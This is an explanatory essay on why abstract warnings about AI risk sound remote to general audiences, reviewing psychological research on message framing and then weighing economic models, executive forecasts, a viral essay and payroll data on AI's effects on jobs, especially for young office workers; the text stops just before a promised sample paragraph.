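# Explaining AI risk to general audiences in present, practical terms

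## Why arguments about advanced AI sound remote to most people

Some people who speak publicly about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) reason from general premises about what machines could eventually do. Others point to something that has already happened to a worker, a family or a company. Both may have the same risk in mind, but audiences tend to find the general version far-fetched. Psychologists and campaigners have offered several explanations for this.

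The claim that AI will be able to do any job sounds remote partly because it gives no date, names no employer, and covers surgeons, plumbers and judges alike. A recent graduate might encounter the same idea when a firm that hired six junior analysts last year hires two this year, and the manager explains that software now writes the first drafts. The graduate can understand this without having an opinion about the future of machines, and can call the firm to check it.

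The general version is an **abstract argument**, a case for a risk that rests on premises about what AI could do rather than on an event or a measurement. **Translation** means restating such an argument as a concrete consequence that a listener can recognise or check. This changes the argument. The graduate's version keeps the idea that machines take over paid work, but it drops the word "any", and with it most of what made the original alarming. It also adds a claim about cause that the original did not need, and that claim may be wrong, since firms cut junior posts for many reasons and the manager may be mistaken. A person can therefore believe either the graduate's story or the general claim without believing the other.

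A **general audience** has no training in AI, economics or philosophy, and includes most lawmakers. A **present harm** is damage linked to AI that is already happening, such as the lost analyst job or a biased decision by an automated system. An **extinction warning** is a public statement that AI could kill everyone. The best known is probably the short statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023.

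A **frame** is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or national security. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, use the word more broadly, for the shared schemas through which people interpret a subject. They interviewed AI professionals, several of whom had trouble explaining their work at home. One told her family simply that she sold data and got money for it. Her translation left out AI but kept the fact she cared about, that she earned a living.

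**Salience** is how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about, which is separate from whether they agree that it is a problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when people rank national problems unprompted, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many listeners, then, think the problem can wait, even though they don't think the warning is false.

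Trippenbach and colleagues give the fullest account of why arguments about advanced AI sound remote to most people. They write as advocates, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI regulation. In their own message test, jobs ranked highest and extinction lowest. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, have a poor feel for exponential growth, engage weakly with anything unconnected to themselves, and are influenced by films. They admit that applying these theories to AI is "inferential", since no direct experiments show the mechanisms at work on this subject. Each explanation therefore holds only if the effect is real and carries over to AI.

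### Psychological distance

An older explanation, which climate campaigners have relied on for years, is **psychological distance**, or how far off an event feels. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds. An event can be distant in time, in place, in likelihood, or socially, when it happens to people unlike oneself. The claim about "any job" is distant in nearly all these ways. It gives no year, mostly concerns other people's work, and may never come true.

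Construal-level theory is the usual explanation of why distance matters. According to the theory, people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about well-dressed people and the celebration of a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Applied to AI, the theory would mean that people think about a distant risk only vaguely until someone makes it seem close.

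Calderon and colleagues then tested that basic link on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They varied one kind of distance at a time and used a standard questionnaire to measure whether people describe actions by their purpose (abstract) or by their steps (concrete). Psychologists measure such effects in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores between people, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect of distance in time was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. The effect of distance in place was 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction from the one predicted, but this disappeared when the team corrected for a flaw in the answer options.

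Defenders of the theory dispute this. In a published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, they object that many participants paid little attention or were not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalysed part of the data and when they ran a new study. The dispute is unresolved, but an effect that appears only under such careful conditions is a weak basis for a communication strategy.

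Communicators need to know whether psychological distance affects concern or action, which Calderon and colleagues did not study. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on climate change. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which public concern falls as the perceived distance of climate change rises. Much of this work is correlational, as *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* points out, and concern could instead affect perceived distance. Someone already worried about floods may see them as near because of that worry.

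van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the literature and came down against the idea. Most people in opinion polls already see climate change as happening now and close by. Those who see it as distant do not necessarily do less about it, and bringing it closer does not reliably make people do more. The finding about polls may not transfer to AI, since a takeover by machines probably does feel further off than a heatwave. The finding about action is the more worrying one for anybody who hopes that a nearer message will be enough.

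Distance may also change what people base their risk judgments on. In the two experiments reported in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, participants with a distant view of climate change relied more on their scepticism when they assessed the risk, while those with a near view relied more on fear. If people respond to AI the same way, a forecast about all jobs would be more likely to make them question whether forecasters are usually right, and a story about this year's vacancies would be more likely to make them worry.

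### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people cope with the dread of knowing they will die through self-esteem and the values of their culture, and they cling to both more tightly after a reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this theory to slogans such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They argue that such a slogan catches people's attention but then makes them defensive, so most dismiss it.

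The theory has done poorly in large replications. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants tried to repeat a well-known experiment from 1994. In the original, Americans who had reflected on their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did. About half the laboratories followed a procedure worked out with the original researchers and other experts, while the rest designed their own from the published description. Neither group reproduced the effect. The pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17, which includes zero.

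Psychologists have raised two objections to the failed replication by Klein and colleagues. The first is timing. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run a study about national loyalty at such a time. Other psychologists objected that Klein and colleagues had departed from their own advance plan, which required each laboratory to have at least 40 people per condition. When these critics dropped the smaller laboratories, the effect reappeared. In response, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, ran the analysis under 45 sets of exclusion rules. In most of them, the data gave positive evidence against the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, reported further failed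 replications.

One part of the theory has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had students at 22 laboratories write about either their own death or dental pain, then complete word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin". Six of the fragments could form words related to death, and students who had written about death formed 0.17 more of these words on average. The reminder does therefore bring death to mind slightly, but the thoughts came most readily straight after the writing, which counts against the theory's idea that people at first push them away.

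Terror management is the weakest of the proposed reasons. None of these experiments tested whether people ignore warnings that mention death, so they do not refute what Trippenbach and colleagues say about AI, but they remove much of the support for it. The advocates' own examples also fit it poorly. They praise *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for moving public opinion, although it depicts mass death. They attribute its success to living memory of Hiroshima and of bombed cities in Europe, which is an explanation from personal experience and leaves little for terror management to explain. The people who campaign about AI extinction today were also moved by warnings of death, so Trippenbach and colleagues have to treat them as psychologically unusual.

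### Growth that doubles

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it were linear. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. In three years it doubles nine times and reaches 512. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and expects it to grow by 1 every four months after that, would predict 10.

| Months elapsed | Doubling every four months | Straight-line guess |
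|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |
| 36 | 512 | 10 |

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months reaches 512 after three years. An observer who sees it rise by 1 in the first four months, and expects the same rise every four months, would guess 10, which is too low by a factor of about 50. Waiting a full year helps less than one might expect. The quantity has risen by 7 by then, and adding 7 for each further year gives 22, still 23 times too low. Half of the final total arrives in the last four months, so the growth looks unremarkable for most of the period in which a warning would be useful.

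Exponential growth bias is the best established of the proposed mechanisms. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, psychologists have documented it since the 1970s, even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In the experiments of *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than four in five participants predicted that other people would underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves. However, participants made smaller errors when they read how long cases took to double than when they read a daily growth rate.

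The arithmetic of doubling is only part of the difficulty with AI. In a pandemic, the number of sick people doubles, but AI specialists disagree about which quantity to track and whether it will keep doubling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months, which would mean a 35-fold rise in three years, and extrapolates to systems 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to a well-known set of measurements and concluded that growth had already passed its steepest point. Rapid gains since then have not supported that timing, but their broader warning that such forecasts are fragile does not depend on it. A listener can therefore understand exponential growth and still doubt that the trend will last.

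People have usually underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, set up in 2021 to forecast AI performance on two difficult tests. Professional forecasters underestimated progress in both that contest and a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more. Trippenbach and colleagues think the same bias explains why *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, won press attention but little lasting engagement. That is plausible, but they don't compare readers who understand the arithmetic with readers who don't.

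### Personal links, vivid cases and films

People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding to claim that people do not engage with issues they cannot connect to their own experience. They write that nobody has a precedent for swarms of nanomachines taking a body apart. Losing a job is easier to relate to, and they report that 60% of students worry about struggling to find work in a world with AI. The memory effect is credible psychology, but it is only a reasonable guess that it also influences which risks people take up as political causes.

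The availability heuristic is meant to explain why some incidents do get the public's attention. People judge how likely or common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues point to Adam Raine, an American teenager whose suicide in 2025 led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Internet searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and international summits, and rose when the press covered such stories in late August 2025. The advocates themselves call search data volatile and a limited guide to lasting concern.

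This heuristic is a source of error, which is a problem for a campaign built on it. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that it leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, and they recommend vivid stories "regardless of how common they may be". A communicator who follows that advice may hold the audience's attention but leave them with less accurate beliefs, and critics who complain of fear-mongering can cite this as evidence.

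*The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have given nearly everyone an example of machines turning on people. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that these films make the danger seem less likely, because they help audiences picture a catastrophe but leave the impression that it belongs with superhero villains. The availability heuristic alone would suggest the opposite, since people tend to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. For the heuristic and this argument both to hold, people would have to remember the example as fiction, so that recalling a scene easily counts against the claim that AI is dangerous.

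The association with science fiction is visible in how people write. Anthis and colleagues sorted the vocabulary of AI coverage into clusters of words that occur in similar contexts. In newspapers, the dystopia cluster consisted almost entirely of science fiction terms. On Twitter, talk of existential risk formed a cluster around phrases such as "take over" and "wipe out", separate from the one containing "terminator" and "robocop". These clusters are little evidence of what people believe. Testing whether listeners who think of *The Terminator* find a warning less credible would take an experiment, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite none.

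### Understanding, agreement and action

A message about risk may have any of three aims: to help people understand the risk well enough to describe what might happen and how, to persuade them that the risk is real or that a policy is right, or to get them to act by writing to a representative, giving money or changing their vote. Evidence that a message achieves one of these aims is weak evidence that it achieves the others.

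Understanding sometimes leads to agreement. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that people mistakenly thought the coronavirus spread linearly, and that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing.

A more recent pair of experiments had mixed results. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under a future policy. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine. Others read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such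 as meeting a celebrity. The personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. It also shifted policy attitudes on satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. On science funding, that difference was only 0.16, and the difference from unrelated writing was not distinguishable from zero.

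Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to do better because the subject was less polarised. They also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the gap. Among participants more familiar with science funding, the effect on attitudes was close to zero. If that holds for AI, personal stories should work best on people who have heard little about the subject, and less well as it becomes more partisan.

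*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March, notes that little research has examined whether people revise their beliefs after hearing structured arguments about the risk of extinction from AI. People who attend a book talk on the subject are also not a typical audience.

Action is the hardest to obtain, and the largest comparison of interventions again concerns the climate. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%. An exercise that tied participants to future generations raised policy support the most. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* counts this exercise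 as reducing social distance, and so counts the result as support for the theory. A third intervention increased information sharing the most. None of the eleven got people to do more of the task that took real effort.

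## The warning that AI will replace office workers

Predictions that AI will take over office work rest on an argument about **labour displacement**, the loss of paid work by people because machines do it instead. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI comes to do nearly every paid task as well as people do.
2. An AI system costs less than the wage of the person who does the task now.
3. Employers replace people with AI wherever that saves money.
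4. Economic growth creates new tasks, and AI takes those too.
5. Demand for human labour therefore falls.

Earlier machines were also cheaper than workers, and employers bought them. Tractors put farmhands out of work, but later generations found jobs that no machine could do. The claim about new tasks rules out such jobs this time, so listeners who know some economic history are likely to challenge it first.

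### Two economic models

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) work through the argument mathematically in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet needs almost none, and walking on two legs over rough ground needs a lot. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises as computing power grows. The tasks also depend on one another. A hospital with many scanners but few nurses, for example, can treat only a few patients. So when machines take over some tasks, people who do the others can earn more, up to a point.

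With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, total output is

Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and L is the amount of labour, set at 1. The formula holds while labour is scarce. Once Φ passes K/(K + L), there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, and some have to compete with machines at things machines already do. The wage then equals what a unit of capital earns, which is 0.5. The simulated economy starts with K at 4.6 and Φ at 0.61. If automation advanced and nobody built more machines, the formula would give these wages:

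| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 1.17 |
| 75% | 0.92 |
| 85% | 0.50 |

The wage falls by almost two-thirds, reaching its lowest point when machines can do about 82% of tasks. A communicator can therefore make the argument without claiming that AI will do every job.

In practice, investors would build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, then with the same values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. They stagnate at the low level if the rate stays above 18%. In the "business as usual" simulation, the rate is 1% and wages rise indefinitely. If full automation arrives within 20 years, or within five, wages collapse before machines take over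 the last task.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a sudden burst of automation, for example of cognitive work, that leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up. Of their scenarios, this one most resembles the public warnings about office jobs, which rarely mention a recovery.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. Energy production and science are his examples of bottlenecks, while hospitality, design and customer support might be supplementary. Under the paper's assumptions, AI eventually becomes able to do all the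 bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, because automating it would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere. Nobody can earn more than it would cost to run an AI system in their place, so wages stop rising with the economy and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

Even so, Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. He argues that if people could produce more in a zone without AGI, an efficient economy would already have put them there. He points out that this proof fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model face roughly this problem, because their old wage depended on cheap machines and full automation raises the return on those machines elsewhere.

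Neither model includes unemployment. In both, wages adjust until everyone has work, and the harm is low pay. A forecaster who predicts mass joblessness has to add a premise, such as that wages cannot fall fast enough or that people refuse to work at the lower wage.

Journalists can also turn an economic model into reassurance. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, according to Restrepo, most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. But Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. He adds that such work may offer people continuity but not rising wages, which a worried reader would want to know.

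### What one report costs

Whether AI is cheaper than a worker depends on the cost of checking its work as well as the price of the software. Suppose a junior analyst costs an employer $40 an hour and writes two short reports in that time, so each report costs $20. An AI system writes a report for $2 of computing. A senior colleague paid $90 an hour then spends six minutes checking it, which adds $9 and brings the total to $11.

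If one AI draft in five is useless and the analyst has to write that report instead, the average cost rises by $4, to $15, which is still below $20. The employer saves money as long as fewer than 45% of the drafts fail. AI can therefore be much less reliable than the analyst and still replace most of the analyst's work.

However, if each check takes 15 minutes, it costs $22.50, and the AI report is more expensive than the analyst's even if every draft is perfect. Checking accounts for most of the cost, so the price of AI services is a poor guide to which jobs are at risk.

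The analyst could also accept less money, and the AI system's cost would set the ceiling on pay that Restrepo describes. At $22 an hour, the analyst's reports would cost $11 each, the same as the AI system's reports with a six-minute check. If AI drafts one day need no checking, the analyst would have to accept $4 an hour to match their cost.

### Objections to the argument

Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The idea comes from trade theory, which holds that a country that is worse at producing everything still gains by concentrating on what it is least bad at. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 60 reports or handle 20 client calls, while the analyst can write 2 reports or handle 4 calls. The AI system gives up three reports for each call it handles, and the analyst gives up only half a report, so the analyst should take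 the calls.

The analyst's four calls free 12 minutes of machine time, so the analyst's hour is worth only what those 12 minutes cost to rent. The analyst can earn at most $20 if the machine rents for $100 an hour, and only $2 if the rent falls to $10. Comparative advantage is a good reply to the claim that people will have nothing left to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on.

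Slow adoption is a stronger objection to any forecast that jobs will vanish by a given year, though it doesn't refute the long-run argument. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a survey by the Banque de France, the French central bank. Of the firms that used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), 31% said they had already seen productivity gains. About two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used it, mainly in support functions, and firms expected a "moderately negative" effect on employment over the next three years. Korinek and Suh also allow for delay, because even after AI can do a task, people keep doing much of it until companies have built enough computing capacity.

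Customers may also want some work done by people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if AI did the work much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Both views may be right, but for different jobs. The warnings mostly concern work like reconciling invoices, and few people care whether a person does that.

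AI may also make workers more productive, which can raise or lower the number an employer needs. If the analyst uses AI to write six reports an hour instead of two, the firm needs a third of the hours for the same reports. If lower prices triple the orders, the firm needs as many hours as before, and if orders more than triple, it hires. The French Treasury's study *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes both effects and concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect.

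On new tasks, Korinek and Suh argue that a new occupation only recombines old abilities. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did before AI existed. An AI system that could do every small task could therefore do any new job made from them. But until AI can do every small task, some new jobs will include parts that need a person. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) observe in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that the wide range of things people can do kept them employed, at rising real wages, through earlier waves of technology.

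### Amodei's forecast

In an interview of 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). White-collar jobs are office and professional jobs, and the article named those in technology, finance, law and consulting.

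Axios paraphrased these figures. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs". The headline used the phrase "white-collar bloodbath", which appears in none of his quotations.

The forecast is much narrower than the abstract argument. It covers junior office workers but not plumbers or surgeons. It has a deadline and uses an unemployment figure that the US government publishes every month. It leaves out wages, which fall the most in the economic models. It also predicts rapid change. Axios described business leaders who see the savings "almost overnight", stop opening new posts, stop refilling old ones, and then replace the staff they have. If employers act in that order, people looking for a first job would be affected first.

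If unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, one in 16 of the people now in work would have lost their jobs and be looking for new ones. If it rose to 20%, one in six would. The original forecast was only that this "could" happen, so no outcome would strictly prove it wrong. Listeners tend to drop the "could" when they repeat a forecast, and then judge the speaker on the stronger version.

Amodei told Axios that AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought most workers were unaware of the danger and lawmakers either did not understand or did not believe it. He wanted government to prepare, and suggested taxing the revenue from each use of an AI model at perhaps 3%, which he noted was against his own financial interest.

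He had also spent that day on stage promoting his company's products, and he knew that critics suspected him of hype, as they do most company leaders who issue warnings. He answered that sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That is a reason to prepare for the possibility, but not to think that half is a better estimate than a tenth.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was among those who thought the forecast was exaggerated. In Paris in June 2025, he told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang expected AI to change everyone's job, but argued that companies tend to hire more people when they become more productive. This is the objection about growing orders, which depends on how much more customers buy. Huang also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use.

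Axios contrasted the forecast with an essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written the previous September. Altman wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He may be right, but future prosperity is little comfort to a lamplighter who has to find other work in the meantime.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no material rise in US unemployment caused by AI, and called this a rebuttal of Amodei. However, McCrory was describing what had happened by the summer of 2026, and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so both could be right. Amodei had also changed his account by then, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Forecasters should revise their forecasts in light of evidence, but the revisions rarely get as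 much attention as the original number.

### Shumer's essay for friends and family

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay titled "Something Big Is Happening" on the social network X in February 2026. Two days later, X's view counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, Brown used the essay to complain that nobody in the industry could speak to ordinary people.

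In Fortune's shortened version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) addresses the people in his life who do not work in technology. He admits that until then he had given them "the polite, cocktail-party version". He asks them to think back to February 2020, when anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd, and says that AI is at the same stage of something much bigger than Covid.

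Shumer's main evidence is his own experience at work. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes. He tells an AI system in plain English what app he wants, leaves the computer for four hours, and comes back to finished software. The AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and fixed what didn't work. A few months earlier, he had to guide and correct the AI.

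The story translates the warning effectively because a reader can picture the empty chair and the finished app without knowing anything about AI, and someone with a $20 subscription can try something similar. It also supports the premise that AI can do the task, at least for one kind of work and one experienced user.

Shumer then extends his own experience to other people's jobs. He writes that tech workers are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened to them, yet in the same sentence he predicts that readers are next. Software is an unusually favourable case because an AI system can run a program to check whether it works, while there is no such immediate test for a lawyer's advice or an auditor's judgment. Shumer does cite a managing partner at a law firm who uses AI for hours every day, but that partner still has a job, and AI helps with it.

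The essay also makes the forecast it borrows sound more certain than it was. Axios wrote that AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Shumer writes that Amodei has predicted AI "will" eliminate 50% of them, and that many people in the industry think he is being conservative.

Shumer advises readers to use the best model available, spend an hour a day experimenting, build up savings and be careful with debt. Most of this is sensible whether or not his forecast comes true. But it fits awkwardly with his claim that AI is also improving at whatever people might retrain for, and he grants that the safer kinds of work only "buy time". Getting ahead of colleagues helps a person for a while, but not everyone can do it at once.

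Critics objected to the tone. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks very quickly, but called the rest of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Shumer told an interviewer he had not been trying to scare people.

### What the employment figures show so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University. They used payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for other firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month until June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with.

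Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

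The number of young people in exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. The 19% is how far that number ended up below where it would have been if it had grown as it did in less exposed occupations. For every 100 young people in each group at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other at the end, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap is therefore growth that didn't happen.

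The 11% fall came mainly from reduced hiring, with little change in how many workers left, so most of it does not represent people losing their jobs. The age group also covers only four years, so nearly everyone in it at the start was too old for it by the end. The claim that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI is wrong about the number, the group, what happened to them and what is known about the cause.

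Journalists have made milder versions of this mistake. An earlier edition of the study reported a 13% relative decline. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, wrote that young workers in exposed jobs "experienced a 13 percent decline in employment", without the comparison that produced the figure. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the finding correctly by keeping the word "relative".

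Reporting that the gap grew from 13% to 19% in a year would also be misleading, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed their method in between. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% eleven months later.

Whether AI caused the gap is still open. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and when they account for remote work and higher interest rates. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use AI mainly to help them work, employment is flat or rising. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the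 ADP sample than in national surveys.

The economic models predict falling wages and full employment, but so far young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have found fewer openings, while base pay has hardly moved. On this point, Amodei's version, in which posts go unfilled, fits the early evidence better than the theory does.

French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found something similar. Their post *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Contract terminations also fell. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees.

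The French press reduced the study to a single figure, and some of the coverage used verbs that exaggerated it. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrote that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 such contracts a year. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, wrote that AI was "stealing" 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates, although the study covered everyone aged 21 to 29. A contract that nobody signs is a real loss to the person who would have signed it, but it is different from a destroyed job, particularly when fewer posts fall vacant because fewer people are leaving them.

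Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) made a similar leap, from a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations to a headline claiming that AI was replacing employees who work from home. Hiring figures cannot show that, because they count new hires, not employees who lose their jobs.

Customer service is a natural place to look for job losses, since chatbots do much the same work. In the United States, employment fell among young customer service workers but held steady or grew among older ones, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

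Employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable evidence of AI's effects, since a manager may blame AI to avoid discussing falling sales. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) study found that the first redundancies linked to AI were mainly in finance and IT, and that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for cuts they make for other reasons.

### How Amodei's forecast stands

US unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025 and 4.1% in October 2026, according to two releases of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (both 2026). It was 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The rate has therefore fallen slightly during the forecast period and remains far from 10%.

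A low unemployment rate can hide trouble because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who gives up and returns to university is no longer counted. In November the US economy lost 6,000 jobs, but unemployment still fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). One month proves little in either direction, though, and economists also point to high interest rates and very low immigration.

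Amodei's range of one to five years began in late May 2025. The first year passed without anything close to the predicted rise. About 18 months have now gone by, but roughly three and a half years remain before the range ends in May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast false.

No published series tracks "entry-level white-collar jobs" exactly. The nearest measure is the 11% fall among young workers in exposed occupations, which took more than three and a half years and is far short of half. If the gap with their peers kept widening at the past year's rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. But that projection would be unreliable if AI's abilities keep doubling or if adoption stalls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether the pattern will speed up, level off or reverse.

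### A forecast, a measurement and a story

Amodei, the Stanford researchers and Shumer each explained a different part of the same argument. Shumer's story is about whether AI can do the task. The payroll study bears on whether employers have begun to hire fewer people as a result, and Amodei's forecast is about how far that will go.

| Translation | What it may truthfully claim | Where it goes too far |
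|---|---|---|
| Amodei's forecast | A well-placed person thinks that half of junior office jobs could go by 2030 | "AI will eliminate half of these jobs" |
| The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, and AI may be part of the reason | "19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI" |
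| Shumer's story | AI now does the technical part of one software founder's job | "It happened to me, so you're next" |

The story is the easiest of the three to remember, and the measurement is the easiest to defend. Only the forecast conveys the scale of what worries people, but it has the least evidence behind it. Jobs ranked highest when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages with the public, so communicators will be tempted to use all three together. That is reasonable if they keep the three distinct and don't present the measurement as proof of the forecast or the story as representative of the workforce.

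None of the three offers evidence that AI will also take the new jobs that growth creates. The general argument depends most on that premise, and a speaker who has described only this year's hiring has not yet given a reason to believe it.

A paragraph for a general reader that stays within the evidence might run as follows:

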